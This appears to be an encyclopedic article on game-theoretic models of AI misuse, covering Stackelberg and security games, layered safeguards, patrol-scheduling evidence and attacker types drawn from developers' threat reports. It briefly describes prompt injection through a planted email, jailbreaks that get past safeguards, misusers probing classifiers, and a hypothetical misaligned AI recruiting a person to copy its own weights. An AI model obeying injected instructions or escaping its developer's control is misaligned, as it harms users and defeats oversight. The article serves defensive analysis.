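# Game-theoretic models of AI misuse and layered defence

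## AI misuse, safeguards and games in which the defender moves first

Game-theoretic models of AI misuse describe the contest between an AI developer and the people who try to use its systems for harm. The developer puts defences in place, and would-be misusers see these and decide whether and how to try to get past them. The developer then learns something from their attempts and changes the defences. Economists and computer scientists developed most of the mathematics for other purposes, such as modelling competition between firms and scheduling airport patrols.

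Game models are useful here because misusers adapt to defences. A filter that would have stopped every attempt in last month's logs may stop few next month, once the people behind those attempts have noticed it. A developer who judges the filter by the old logs would then overrate it. With a game model, the developer can estimate how well a defence performs after misusers have responded to it.

### What counts as misuse

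*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, adds that the harm must go against the developer's intent. This condition gives the game two opposing players, the developer and the user. An army that builds a model to plan its own attacks may intentionally cause great harm, but its developer and user want the same thing. Formal models represent the misuser, meaning a person or group that uses an AI system to cause harm, as the attacker.

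Prompt injection differs from misuse, in which the account holder is the adversary. Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise her email, and one message contains an instruction for the assistant to send her files to a stranger. The worker has done nothing wrong and would gladly help to stop him. The stranger may have no account with the developer, in which case account bans and identity checks would not affect him.

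Writers use these terms loosely, which can make a model's inputs wrong. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a news summary of Bengio and colleagues' findings, uses "prompt injection" for techniques that bypass safeguards in general, and gives a success rate of about 50% with ten attempts. Bengio and colleagues chart prompt-injection results that developers reported for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. A modeller has to check what those attempts were before using the figure as the chance that a misuser obtains harmful help.

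A model can also cause harm without a malicious user. Shah and colleagues use *misalignment* for cases where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and they treat such a system much as a security team treats an untrusted insider. The threat of losing an account can deter a fraudster, but it is hard to say how it would affect a model. They warn that real cases can combine misuse and misalignment. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own weights, the numerical parameters that define the model.

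Misusers typically rely on jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should have withheld. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain with little extra effort. It differs from other jailbreaks largely in the total effort required, because a misuser who has found one can reuse it until the developer blocks it.

### Safeguards from sign-up to output

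A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to stop or limit misuse. The usual ones are easiest to understand in the order a user meets them, starting at the registration page.

At sign-up, the developer can ask for proof of identity, or restrict a model with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and approved uses. Shah and colleagues describe the benefit as a smaller surface for inappropriate access, meaning that fewer people can attempt misuse. Some legitimate users will fail the check or refuse to take it.

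Other safeguards are built into the model before anyone uses it. Developers filter harmful material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues read the evidence as showing that this works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Developers also train the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. In adversarial training, they construct attacks on the model and train it to handle them, but this requires specific examples of failure, and attackers keep finding new ones. "Unlearning" methods try to remove a dangerous capability entirely. Shah and colleagues call this ideal but technically elusive, and it can also damage beneficial uses.

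Then the user sends a request. A classifier, a smaller model that scores text for likely harm, may screen the request before the main model answers, and another may screen the answer before the user sees it. Between these two checks, some developers monitor the main model's internal activations or its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before replying. Bengio and colleagues rate input and output filters as very effective against misuse and accidental harm, but note that they need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks. If the model can act as well as write, the developer can confine it to a sandbox, which limits what it can access, or require a person to approve certain steps.

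After the model replies, the developer can monitor the whole account rather than single messages, because a request that looks harmless alone may look suspicious beside forty others from the same user. The developer can then suspend or ban the account, though this risks hindering safety researchers whose work resembles misuse. At a later stage, watermarks and other marks of origin prevent little misuse, but they help investigators trace where content came from.

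Each safeguard that a misuser must get past is a layer, and engineers call the use of several layers defence-in-depth. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers are adopting this approach to limit the damage when any single safeguard fails. Bengio and colleagues include the word "independent" in their definition of it. Independence matters because two classifiers with the same blind spot may miss the same attack. Every layer also produces false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request, so the developer cannot simply block everything suspicious.

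### Players, payoffs and two kinds of equilibrium

In game theory, a game has players, and each player has a set of strategies, which are complete plans of action. Each combination of strategies gives every player a utility, or payoff, a number that is higher for outcomes the player prefers and need not represent money. A pure strategy settles on one action, while a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to several. For example, a developer's reviewers might read a random sample of, say, one in fifty flagged conversations.

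A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This is the standard solution when the players move at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and then responds. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses the commitment that gives it the highest payoff, knowing that the follower will play a best response, and the follower plays that response.

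Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) use a very small game in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* to show how much the order of moves can matter. The leader chooses U or D, and the follower chooses L or R. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
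| **Leader plays D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players move simultaneously, U gives the leader one unit more than D whatever the follower does. The leader gets 2 rather than 1 if the follower plays L, and 4 rather than 3 if the follower plays R, so the leader plays U. The follower can work this out and plays L, because against U, L gives the follower 1 and R gives 0. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore U with L, and the leader gets 2.

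If the leader commits to D and the follower can see this, the follower does better with R, and the leader gets 3. The leader gains by committing to an action that it would never choose in simultaneous play. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) stresses that the commitment must be real. If the leader only announces D, it will want to switch back to U and collect 4. The follower expects this and plays L.

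The leader does better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Let *p* be the probability that the leader plays D. The follower expects 1 − *p* from L and *p* from R, so it is willing to play R once *p* reaches 0.5. While the follower plays R, the leader expects 4(1 − *p*) + 3*p* = 4 − *p*, so the leader's best choice is the lowest *p* at which the follower will still play R. This is *p* = 0.5, which gives the leader 3.5.

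The example also illustrates Conitzer's general procedure for solving such games. For each action of the follower, the procedure finds the leader's best mix among those that make that action a best response. It then selects the mix that gives the leader the highest payoff. If the follower is to play L, *p* can be at most 0.5, and the leader's payoff of 2 − *p* is at most 2. If the follower is to play R, the leader can get at most 3.5. Finding the best mix for each action is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently even when the game is large. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding Nash equilibria of general two-player games.

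At an exactly even mix the follower is indifferent between L and R, and the leader would get only 1.5 if the follower chose L. The leader gets 3.5 only by the convention that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. A solution with this rule is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. If BR(*x*) is the set of the follower's best responses to the leader's strategy *x*, the leader chooses *x* to maximise its own payoff, assuming that the follower plays the action in BR(*x*) that is best for the leader. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) that the rule ensures an optimal solution is well defined. Without it, the leader could play D with probability 0.51 and get 3.49, or 0.501 and get 3.499, but it would have no best strategy because it could always gain a little more by moving closer to an even mix.

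In practice, a developer would want a wider margin than that, because it can only estimate what misusers want. Suppose the follower's payoff from U and L is actually 1.1 (an illustrative figure). A leader that plays D with probability 0.51 then no longer gets the response it was counting on, and its payoff is 1.49. With probability 0.55, it still gets that response and a payoff of 3.45. That is 0.05 less than the 3.5 it could approach with a narrower margin if its estimate were correct.

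### Why commitment helps

Relabelling the moves turns the game into a crude model of misuse. The developer, as leader, chooses strict screening of requests (D) or light screening (U), and the misuser, as follower, chooses to attack (L) or stay away (R). Strict screening lowers the developer's payoff by one unit, through false refusals and computing power, and an attack lowers it by two. The follower's choice depends only on the differences between its payoffs, and these match those of a misuser who gains one unit by attacking under light screening, loses one by attacking under strict screening, and gets nothing by staying away.

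In simultaneous play, the misuser expects the developer to avoid giving up a unit of payoff on strict screening, and so attacks. If the developer instead visibly screens a random half of all requests strictly, it removes the reason to attack and gives up only half as much as it would by screening every request that way. This is called deterrence, which means that attacking is worth less to the attacker than not attacking (or, under the friendly tie-breaking rule, no more).

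The saving depends on the misuser not knowing which requests will meet the strict screen. If the misuser can tell, it attacks when screening is light and stays away otherwise. The developer then gets 2 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 2.5, which is worse than strict screening throughout. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives the general argument that randomising helps a defender only because the attacker responds to the probabilities and cannot see the current draw. A developer that randomises must therefore keep each draw secret, even if it publishes the odds.

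A leader who commits to a well-chosen mixed strategy does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium, given the same tie-breaking rule. The leader can always commit to its Nash strategy, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is then among the follower's best responses. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved a version of the result for the leader's whole set of equilibrium payoffs. Committing to a pure strategy can leave the leader worse off, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a leader who commits to Rock loses to a follower who plays Paper.

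### How far a developer resembles a leader

A developer's safeguards are running before a misuser opens an account, and the misuser can probe them by sending requests and seeing which are answered. This puts the developer close to the position of the leader in a Stackelberg game. The Stackelberg model also requires the attacker to know less. As Korzhyk and colleagues point out, a follower who has seen the defence doesn't need to know the defender's payoffs, whereas an attacker in the simultaneous game needs them to work out what the defender will do. The weaker requirement suits AI misuse because few misusers could say how much a false refusal harms a company.

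The model has been used in physical security. Police at Los Angeles International Airport used a Stackelberg program called ARMOR to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service used another, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights. In both cases, an attacker could watch the pattern over time without knowing where the officers would be on any given day.

AI safeguards are harder to observe. A misuser sees refusals and bans, but not the classifier's threshold or how often a person reads the logs. Korzhyk and colleagues raise the same doubt about undercover officers, and suggest that simultaneous play may describe such cases better, since an attacker may not bother to gather information that is hard to get. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) defend the assumption of an observant attacker as a "conservative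 design principle". They study audits of the human feedback used to train models, where tamperers can learn part of the auditing pattern. They argue that a policy that works despite partial leaks will probably work under milder conditions too.

That is sensible but not always true. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, a follower who cannot see the leader's strategy plays L. The leader then gets 1.5 from the even mix but would get 2 from U. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this danger is absent from many security games, the class of models in which a defender spreads limited resources over targets and the attacker picks one. In these games the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, provided that any resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. The defender can then use it without knowing whether anyone is watching. But the guarantee fails when the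 attacker can strike several targets at once, as a misuser with a dozen accounts can. In their experiments with such attackers, the defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies differed in a relatively large number of games.

The other weak point is that a Stackelberg leader cannot go back on its commitment, while a developer can retrain a classifier overnight. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which developers keep updating models against newly discovered weaknesses and adversaries keep looking for more. One way to fix the model is to have the leader commit to a rule for changing its defences. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020) does this for computer systems that switch between configurations. The defender fixes how long to wait before each move and the probability of moving from each configuration to every other, and each move counts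 as a loss to the defender. The attacker learns the whole rule by persistent probing and also knows the previous configuration, but not the current one. Li, Shen and Zheng call this a worst case for the defender.

A fixed rule still leaves out the developer who sees a particular attack and designs a response to it. Modelling that response requires a further move in the game. A developer that publishes its model's weights for download does not have this move, because it cannot recall the weights or change the safeguards in copies that others keep.

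### Why the game need not be zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss in every outcome. Misuse usually doesn't fit this definition, although assuming that it does makes the mathematics easier. Korzhyk and colleagues, drawing on work about terrorism, note that an attacker's payoff can depend on the cost of mounting the attack and the target's propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. A criminal who extorts a hospital gains the ransom, but the hospital and its patients may lose far more. When a classifier turns away a chemistry teacher, the developer loses something and no misuser gains.

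The misuser and the developer can both prefer no attempt to a failed one, because a failed attempt wastes the time one spends trying and the other spends investigating. A zero-sum game cannot represent this shared preference, since no outcome in it can be better than another for both players. It also leaves out the value of commitment. Conitzer shows that in two-player zero-sum games the leader's best mixed commitments are exactly its Nash strategies, so moving first with a mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts. A modeller who assumes zero-sum payoffs therefore rules out the gain from 2 to 3.5.

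The assumption that misusers want whatever hurts the developer most is still useful in one case, when the developer knows nothing about what they want. The developer can then compute the strategy with the best guaranteed result. If its estimates of harm are right, no attacker can make it do worse than that, whatever the attacker's motives. The drawback is that the developer spends some of its budget defending against attacks that nobody wants to make.

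## Setting the order of moves

A modeller can represent the same contest between a developer and a misuser as several different games. The solution depends on how much time each move covers, the order of the moves, and what each side has seen when it moves. In one example below, a developer would conclude that it should do nothing if it left its own last move out of the model. With that move included, it finds a way to prevent the attack at little loss to itself.

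### Choosing the time unit

A single move can cover one prompt or the whole life of a model, and different safeguards come into play at each scale.

| Time unit | Developer commits to | Misuser then | Developer can reply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Refusal training and classifiers | Sends a request | Answering, refusing or ending the conversation |
| Account | Sign-up checks and rules for suspension | Opens an account and uses it | Restricting or banning the account |
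| Campaign | Monitoring and a team of investigators | Makes linked attempts from many accounts | Removing the whole group of accounts |
| Model release | Safeguards and access rules at launch | Chooses this model, another one or neither | Changing the safeguards or the next release |

The unit of play should match the decision the developer faces. A game over single prompts cannot help a developer decide whether to hire more investigators, because investigators have no move in it. A game over model releases is too coarse for setting the score at which a classifier blocks a message. The payoffs also change with the unit. A refusal may delay a misuser by a few seconds, while a ban removes their account and means they have to set up another.

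The order of moves depends on what each player knows as well as on when they act. If a developer retrains a classifier on Monday and a misuser who does not know about the change sends a request on Tuesday, the misuser moves later but cannot respond to the change, so game theorists treat the two moves as simultaneous.

Speed matters for a similar reason. If a developer updates a classifier once a week and a misuser makes 200 attempts a day (illustrative figures), the misuser gets 1,400 attempts at each version. That may be enough to learn what the classifier blocks, so it makes sense to model the developer as the leader. If the developer instead adjusts its safeguards within minutes of each attempt, the misuser is closer to being the leader.

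What the attacker can see may matter more than how much equipment the defender buys. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, modelled an infiltrator trying to cross the US border near Yuma, Arizona, by the known route with the lowest chance of detection. With no new security, that chance was 0.04. Two checkpoints, an observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 stretches of road raised it only to 0.11, because the infiltrator could see them all and plan around them. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 0.6.

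Brown and colleagues have little confidence in the absolute figures and more in the comparison. They also expect infiltrators to catch on eventually, because the game repeats. A developer that keeps a new classifier secret may gain a similar advantage, but it should not count on that advantage lasting.

### Two moves or three

Brown and colleagues use three kinds of model, which differ in when the defender moves. In an attacker-defender model, the defences are already in place. The attacker chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then runs what is left of the system as well as it can. They applied this model to part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve in Louisiana and found that destroying its two storage sites would cut output to zero. If the defender protected a backbone of core components, attackers would have to destroy at least seven other components before output fell below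 half. An AI developer asks a similar question when it hires a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, to look for the worst failure of its existing safeguards.

In a defender-attacker model, the defender chooses its defences, the attacker responds, and the game ends. The border example has this form, which suits decisions that the developer cannot revise within the period, such as which safeguards to build into a model before publishing its weights.

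A defender-attacker-defender model adds a last move for the defender. Brown and colleagues write it as

min over *w*, max over *x*, min over *y* of *cy*.

Here *w* is the set of defences the defender chooses within a budget, *x* is the attack, *y* is how the defender operates the system afterwards, and *cy* is the resulting cost. The defender chooses *w* knowing that the attacker will then choose the most damaging *x*, and that the defender will respond with the *y* that limits the damage.

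They tried this on a hypothetical electricity grid with 69 power lines, where attackers could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour. Protecting the four lines hit in that attack, and using the other four protections as well as possible, reduced the cost of the worst remaining attack to $538,192 an hour. The best plan reduced it to $421,028 and protected only two of the original four lines. The attackers left the other two alone, because they could now do more damage elsewhere. A developer that responds to an incident by closing every route the misuser took could waste part of its budget in the same way.

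These models are zero-sum and assume that the attacker always attacks, so they can't represent deterrence. The defender's last move is also credible in them, because a grid operator would want to run a damaged grid efficiently anyway. An AI developer might be more reluctant to make its last move if that meant, for example, switching off a feature that thousands of customers use. To represent such a case, a modeller needs separate payoffs for the two sides and an option for the attacker not to attack.

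### Solving a three-move game backwards

The standard method for such a game is backward induction. The modeller works out what the player making the last move would do in each situation, then works back one move at a time, assuming that each player foresees what comes later. Iqbal, Honhaga and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability and Defence*, apply the method to a battle between drones and tanks. Their game requires players to move in sequence, know all earlier moves and know each other's payoffs. They warn that the last condition rarely holds in military settings, and it is unlikely to hold for misuse either.

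In one illustrative game, the developer moves first and can buy a filter, readiness to respond, both or neither. Readiness might mean having a trained team that can trace a misuse campaign and shut it down. The misuser sees what the developer has bought and decides whether to attack. If the misuser attacks, a developer that bought readiness decides whether to respond.

An attack is worth 6 units to the misuser, costs 3 to mount, and does the developer 10 units of harm. The filter costs the developer 2 and raises the cost of an attack to 5. Readiness to respond costs 1.5, and responding costs 1 more. A response cuts the harm from 10 to 3 and the attack's value to the misuser from 6 to 2.

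At the last move, a developer that responds loses 1 + 3 = 4, and one that does nothing loses 10, so a developer with readiness will respond. The 1.5 doesn't affect this choice because the developer has already spent it. The misuser foresees the response and compares the value of an attack with the loss from carrying it out. The developer can then compare its four options.

| Developer buys | Misuser's net gain from attacking | Misuser's choice | Developer's total loss |
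|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 − 3 = 3 | Attacks | 10 |
| Filter only | 6 − 5 = 1 | Attacks | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Readiness only | 2 − 3 = −1 | Stays away | 1.5 |
| Both | 2 − 5 = −3 | Stays away | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |

The filter makes the attack more expensive but leaves it worthwhile, so the developer pays for the filter and still suffers the harm. Readiness alone is the best choice because it deters the misuser. A modeller who used only two moves would see just the first two rows of the table and advise the developer to buy nothing.

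In this example, readiness works without ever being used, which can make its funding hard to justify. It works this well only if the misuser knows about it. A misuser who doesn't know will attack, and the developer will lose 1.5 + 1 + 3 = 5.5. This is better than 10 but much worse than 1.5, so the developer has a reason to publicise its ability to respond, even if it keeps the details secret.

The filter, which was a waste of money by itself, can become worth buying once the response is in place. Suppose the response is weaker and cuts the attack's value only to 4. With the response alone, the misuser still gains 4 − 3 = 1 by attacking, so it attacks and the developer loses 5.5. With both safeguards, the misuser would lose 1 by attacking, so it stays away and the developer loses 3.5. A developer that scored each safeguard separately would miss the benefit of combining them.

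### When the threat is not credible

Now suppose that using the response costs 8 instead of 1, perhaps because it means suspending a popular service. Once an attack has happened, the developer would lose 8 + 3 = 11 by responding and 10 by doing nothing, so it would not respond. The misuser can predict this, so it attacks. The developer then loses 11.5 (10 from the harm and 1.5 spent on readiness), which is more than it would have lost if it had bought nothing.

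Game theorists call a threat credible if the player would want to carry it out when the time came. Here the response prevents 7 units of harm, so the threat is credible only if using it causes the developer less than 7 units of other losses. A developer that wants to rely on a response with larger losses must either reduce them or commit in advance to using it. It might automate the response, or promise it in a contract that would be expensive to break. If the commitment is binding, the misuser in the example stays away and the developer's loss falls back to 1.5.

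Somebody may still attack, out of ignorance or stubbornness. The developer must then carry out a response it would rather not use, and its total loss is 1.5 + 8 + 3 = 12.5. If *q* is the chance of this happening, the developer's expected loss is 1.5 + 11*q*, which is below the 10 it would lose by buying nothing as long as *q* is less than about 0.77. The commitment is probably worth making in this example, but the case for it is weaker against people who don't follow news about AI safeguards.

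Repetition can also make a threat credible. In a repeated game, the players play the same game many times and can base each move on what happened before. Responding to today's attack uses 8 units and leaves the developer 1 unit worse off overall than doing nothing. But if the response deters even one later misuser, it saves the developer 10 units. This works only if later misusers hear about the response and there are enough of them to matter.

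It also requires that nobody knows which round will be the last. If both sides know, the developer has no reason to respond to the last attack, because there is no later misuser to deter. Misusers can foresee this, so responding to the second-to-last attack would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first attack. Few developers know when the last attack on a model will come, although one that has announced the model's retirement date may come close to knowing.

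### Sharing out scarce inspectors

Human investigators, unlike classifiers, cannot read every message. Security games model this kind of scarcity, and they usually assume that the attacker knows how likely the defender is to cover each target. In the standard version that Kim and colleagues describe, the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether the defender has covered it, so each target has four payoffs, two for each player.

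In this example, which again uses illustrative numbers, a developer has enough investigators to watch only one of two misuse routes each day. A successful attack through the first route gives the misuser a payoff of 4 and the developer a payoff of −4. For the second route, the payoffs are 2 and −2. Investigators stop any attack on the route they are watching, and both sides then get 0.

If the developer always watches the first route, the misuser takes the second and the developer loses 2. If it always watches the second, it loses 4. The best fixed choice is therefore to watch the first route.

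If the developer watches the first route with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*, the misuser expects 4(1 − *p*) from the first and 2*p* from the second, and will take the route with the larger expected payoff. The developer does best by making the two payoffs equal. Solving 4(1 − *p*) = 2*p* gives *p* = 2/3, and the developer's expected loss is then 4/3 whichever route the misuser takes.

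The developer gains by being more likely to inspect the more valuable route while keeping some chance of inspecting the other. If it tosses a fair coin (*p* = 1/2), the misuser takes the first route and expects a payoff of 2, so the developer does no better than with its best fixed choice.

If an attack by either route reduces the misuser's payoff by 1.5, the weighted schedule deters the misuser entirely, since 4/3 is less than 1.5. The fixed schedule and the coin toss would both leave the misuser with a net gain of 0.5.

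The result depends on how good the investigators are. If they stop only half of the attacks on the route they are watching, the misuser's expected gain from the first route becomes 4 − 2*p*, which is at least 2 whatever the developer does. The developer should then always watch the first route, and randomising gains it nothing. A developer should therefore measure how often its investigators catch misuse before designing a random schedule for them.

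### Security games for AI oversight

Kim and colleagues propose using security games at three stages of an AI system's life. During training, the targets are pieces of human feedback. Before release, the targets are subject areas such as coding, medicine and law, and the defender divides its reviewers among them. Coding errors may be frequent but mild, while rarer medical errors could do much more damage, so allocating reviewers by error rate alone would misplace them. Once assigned through the game, reviewers use red-teaming and similar methods within their areas.

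After release, the targets are users' tasks. A company that runs several models of different cost and reliability decides which model, or team of models, handles each task. An attack is a harmful prompt aimed at a task that the company has given to a weaker model.

Kim and colleagues also let the attacker represent nature, meaning ordinary failures that nobody intends. This assumption is cautious, but it can waste reviewers' effort, because a medical error does not move to another subject when reviewers start looking for it. Brown and colleagues complain that companies confuse random events with the acts of an intelligent attacker, and urge them to separate the two before doing any analysis. A developer would do well to make the same distinction, and to allocate reviewers against accidents by expected harm.

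The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the payoffs, and the risks of different models across tasks are often unknown. The tasks people give to a language model have no natural list, unlike an airport's terminals, and some failures appear only when several models interact. Human and automated reviewers make different kinds of mistakes, which existing security games do not represent well. Developers would also have to infer what attackers want from limited records of jailbreaks and red-team tests. Kim and colleagues think real deployments may need games with several stages, which would bring back the questions of credibility discussed above.

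### What happened in airports, ports and trains

The case for security games rests partly on their use by police and security agencies. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, collected the evidence on ARMOR, which police at Los Angeles International Airport began using in August 2007. In the game model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams that chose terminals uniformly at random. The result held up fairly well when the researchers changed their assumptions. The defender's payoffs were similar even if an attacker indifferent between targets chose the one worst for the police.

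Those comparisons depend on the model's payoffs being correct, so the researchers also tested the schedules on people. Paid subjects played a game in which they tried to rob pirates who were guarding treasure. Some subjects knew the pirates' strategy perfectly and others knew nothing about it. ARMOR's method beat uniform random guarding in every condition. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory subjects differ from real attackers.

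The evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive, since nobody knows how many weapons got through. A simple comparison with earlier years would not settle the matter either. Before ARMOR, the police kept one checkpoint in place all day and followed a fixed, repeating sequence. Afterwards they used several checkpoints and moved them during the day, but they also had a larger budget. Security experts praised the system, and police officers did not override its schedules, although they could have. Deterrence, which may be the main benefit, is generally impossible to measure directly, because that would require counting attacks that never happened.

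The evidence from ports has a similar gap. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *game theory* page, in tests in Boston a scheduling program called PROTECT eliminated the patterns in earlier patrols and sent more patrols to high-value sites. These changes improved the schedule, but they do not show how attackers reacted.

Kim and colleagues repeat an estimate that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million, and course slides from Harvard University (2022) list savings of $30 million for ARMOR and $35 million for PROTECT. These totals are hard to use as evidence of deterrence. Milind Tambe, who helped to develop these systems, co-wrote both Taylor and colleagues' evaluation and Kim and colleagues' proposal, so more independent evaluations would be welcome.

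A trial on the Los Angeles Metro came closer to a controlled experiment. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of scheduling ticket checks on the Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. A pair of officers followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and uniform random ones on 10, for patrols of up to two hours, without being told which kind they had. A smartphone application gave them new instructions if they were delayed, and they could also ask to move if they thought their current location was unproductive. They asked to move almost every day with the random schedules and never with the game-theoretic ones.

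The officers evidently found the game-theoretic schedules more sensible. This complicates the comparison, because they supplemented the random schedules somewhat with their own judgement. The 21 days of short patrols also gave passengers too little time to learn the odds of a check. The trial therefore tested the schedules only against people who had not studied them, so it could not test the central claim of a Stackelberg model, that attackers will observe a commitment and change their behaviour.

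In simulations for the same project, a 5% chance of delay raised fare evasion on the Red Line from 11.2% to 74.3% when officers abandoned their schedule after any delay. Evasion barely rose when the schedule specified what officers should do next from wherever they were. Investigators of AI misuse also get pulled away to urgent cases, so a developer that randomises their work should plan for interruptions.

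AI misuse is in some ways easier to study than terrorism. Taylor and colleagues contrast terrorism with fraud detection, where attacks are frequent, companies hold large records of them, and staff can often tell afterwards which decisions were wrong. Companies can also test several strategies at once on live data. An AI developer could do the same by randomly assigning accounts to two inspection schedules and comparing how much misuse each one finds. The advantage is smaller for the rarest and most harmful kinds of misuse, where a developer may have almost no past cases.

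Deterrence would remain hard to measure even with plenty of data. Misusers who hear about inspections will respond to the overall risk of getting caught, whichever group their accounts are in, so a comparison between the groups could miss the effect. Some of those who leave will also seek help elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues count it as a success for the airport if an attacker chooses another target instead. A developer could use the same definition, but the eventual victims are no safer if the misuser gets equally good help from a rival's model.

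## Describing misusers with different aims and means

A safeguard may stop one misuser, drive another to a rival's model and slow down a third. A teenager testing a chatbot for fun may give up after one refusal, while a criminal who expects a ransom may keep trying for months. Game theorists represent these differences by grouping misusers into attacker types, each with the same aims, skills, budget and alternatives.

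### Building an attacker type

A type needs enough detail to predict how its members will react when the defence changes. Seven attributes do most of this work.

| Attribute | Role in the model | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Determines what counts as success and who suffers | Targets and requests |
| Value of success | Limits what the misuser is willing to spend | Ransom demands, prices of services |
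| Skill | Changes the chance of success and the hours needed | Quality of the work, errors |
| Budget | Limits what the misuser is able to spend | Number of accounts, paid tools |
| Patience | Reduces the value of a delayed success | Length of the campaign, returns after a ban |
| Fear of being caught | Adds a possible loss to every attempt | Efforts to hide an identity |
| Outside option | Gives the misuser something to fall back on | Use of other models and tools |

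A simple formula combines them. Let *V* be the value of success, *p* the chance of success and *c* the evasion cost, meaning the time or money a misuser must spend to get past the safeguards. Let *q* be the chance of getting caught and *S* the loss that would follow. An attack is worth *pV* − *c* − *qS* to the misuser. They attack if this exceeds *W*, the value of their outside option, and they have the time or money to cover *c*.

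A misuser's skill affects *p* and *c*, since the same safeguard might take an expert two hours to get past and a novice two hundred. Patience affects *V*. If a misuser discounts success by 10% for each week of delay (an illustrative rate), a success ten weeks away is worth about 35% as much as an immediate one.

The formula omits harm to victims because most misusers do not count it as a loss to themselves. This harm belongs in the developer's payoff, and the modeller has to estimate it separately for each type of misuser.

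### Types in the threat reports

AI developers publish threat reports about operations they have found and shut down. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and its cases suggest several distinct types of misuser.

Extortionists offer the clearest evidence of how much misusers hope to gain. One Russian-speaking group stole data from a company and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. A safeguard that added a few hundred hours of work would hardly discourage someone expecting that much. The group also tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed.

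Scammers usually earn less from each victim and need more victims. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) lists romance scams and fake legal services among the cases in which OpenAI banned accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient and error-free. Such a network could carry on without AI, so getting past a safeguard is worth only the labour it saves. A modeller who set *V* to the full proceeds of the scam and *W* to zero would overestimate how hard the network would try to get past the safeguard.

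State spies have larger budgets and plan further ahead. Anthropic found a Russian espionage operation that planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected its tools, AI agents rebuilt them, so each detection set the operation back less.

Political activists may care about causes that have no obvious monetary value. One French-speaking hacktivist pursued 42 targets connected with European politics and got into the internal systems of at least 14. The hacktivist worked for a month using stolen API keys, which are credentials that let software use a model through a customer's account. A stolen key also makes the attacker less afraid of being caught, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

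Influence operators can be harder to classify. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. It took different political sides in different places, which suggests that paying customers chose its positions. Most of the articles found little or no real audience, so estimating harm from the number of articles would have greatly overstated it.

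Technical skill was only a weak guide to a misuser's risk in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. The paper gave each account a risk score based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of attack techniques had a correlation of 0.27. The operation with the maximum score of 100 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

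The score measures how much concern a case deserves, not whether an attack will succeed. Even so, the weak correlations are a good reason to model skill and harm separately. Anthropic goes further, saying that intent now distinguishes criminal groups from state-sponsored ones better than sophistication does. For example, two undergraduates were among the operators of an espionage campaign against roughly fifty organisations.

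### What the reports leave out

These cases are weak evidence of how common each type of misuser is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity and that its cases "aren't typical misuse". They include hardly any pranksters, although a popular chatbot must attract many, and they omit people who saw the safeguards and decided not to try.

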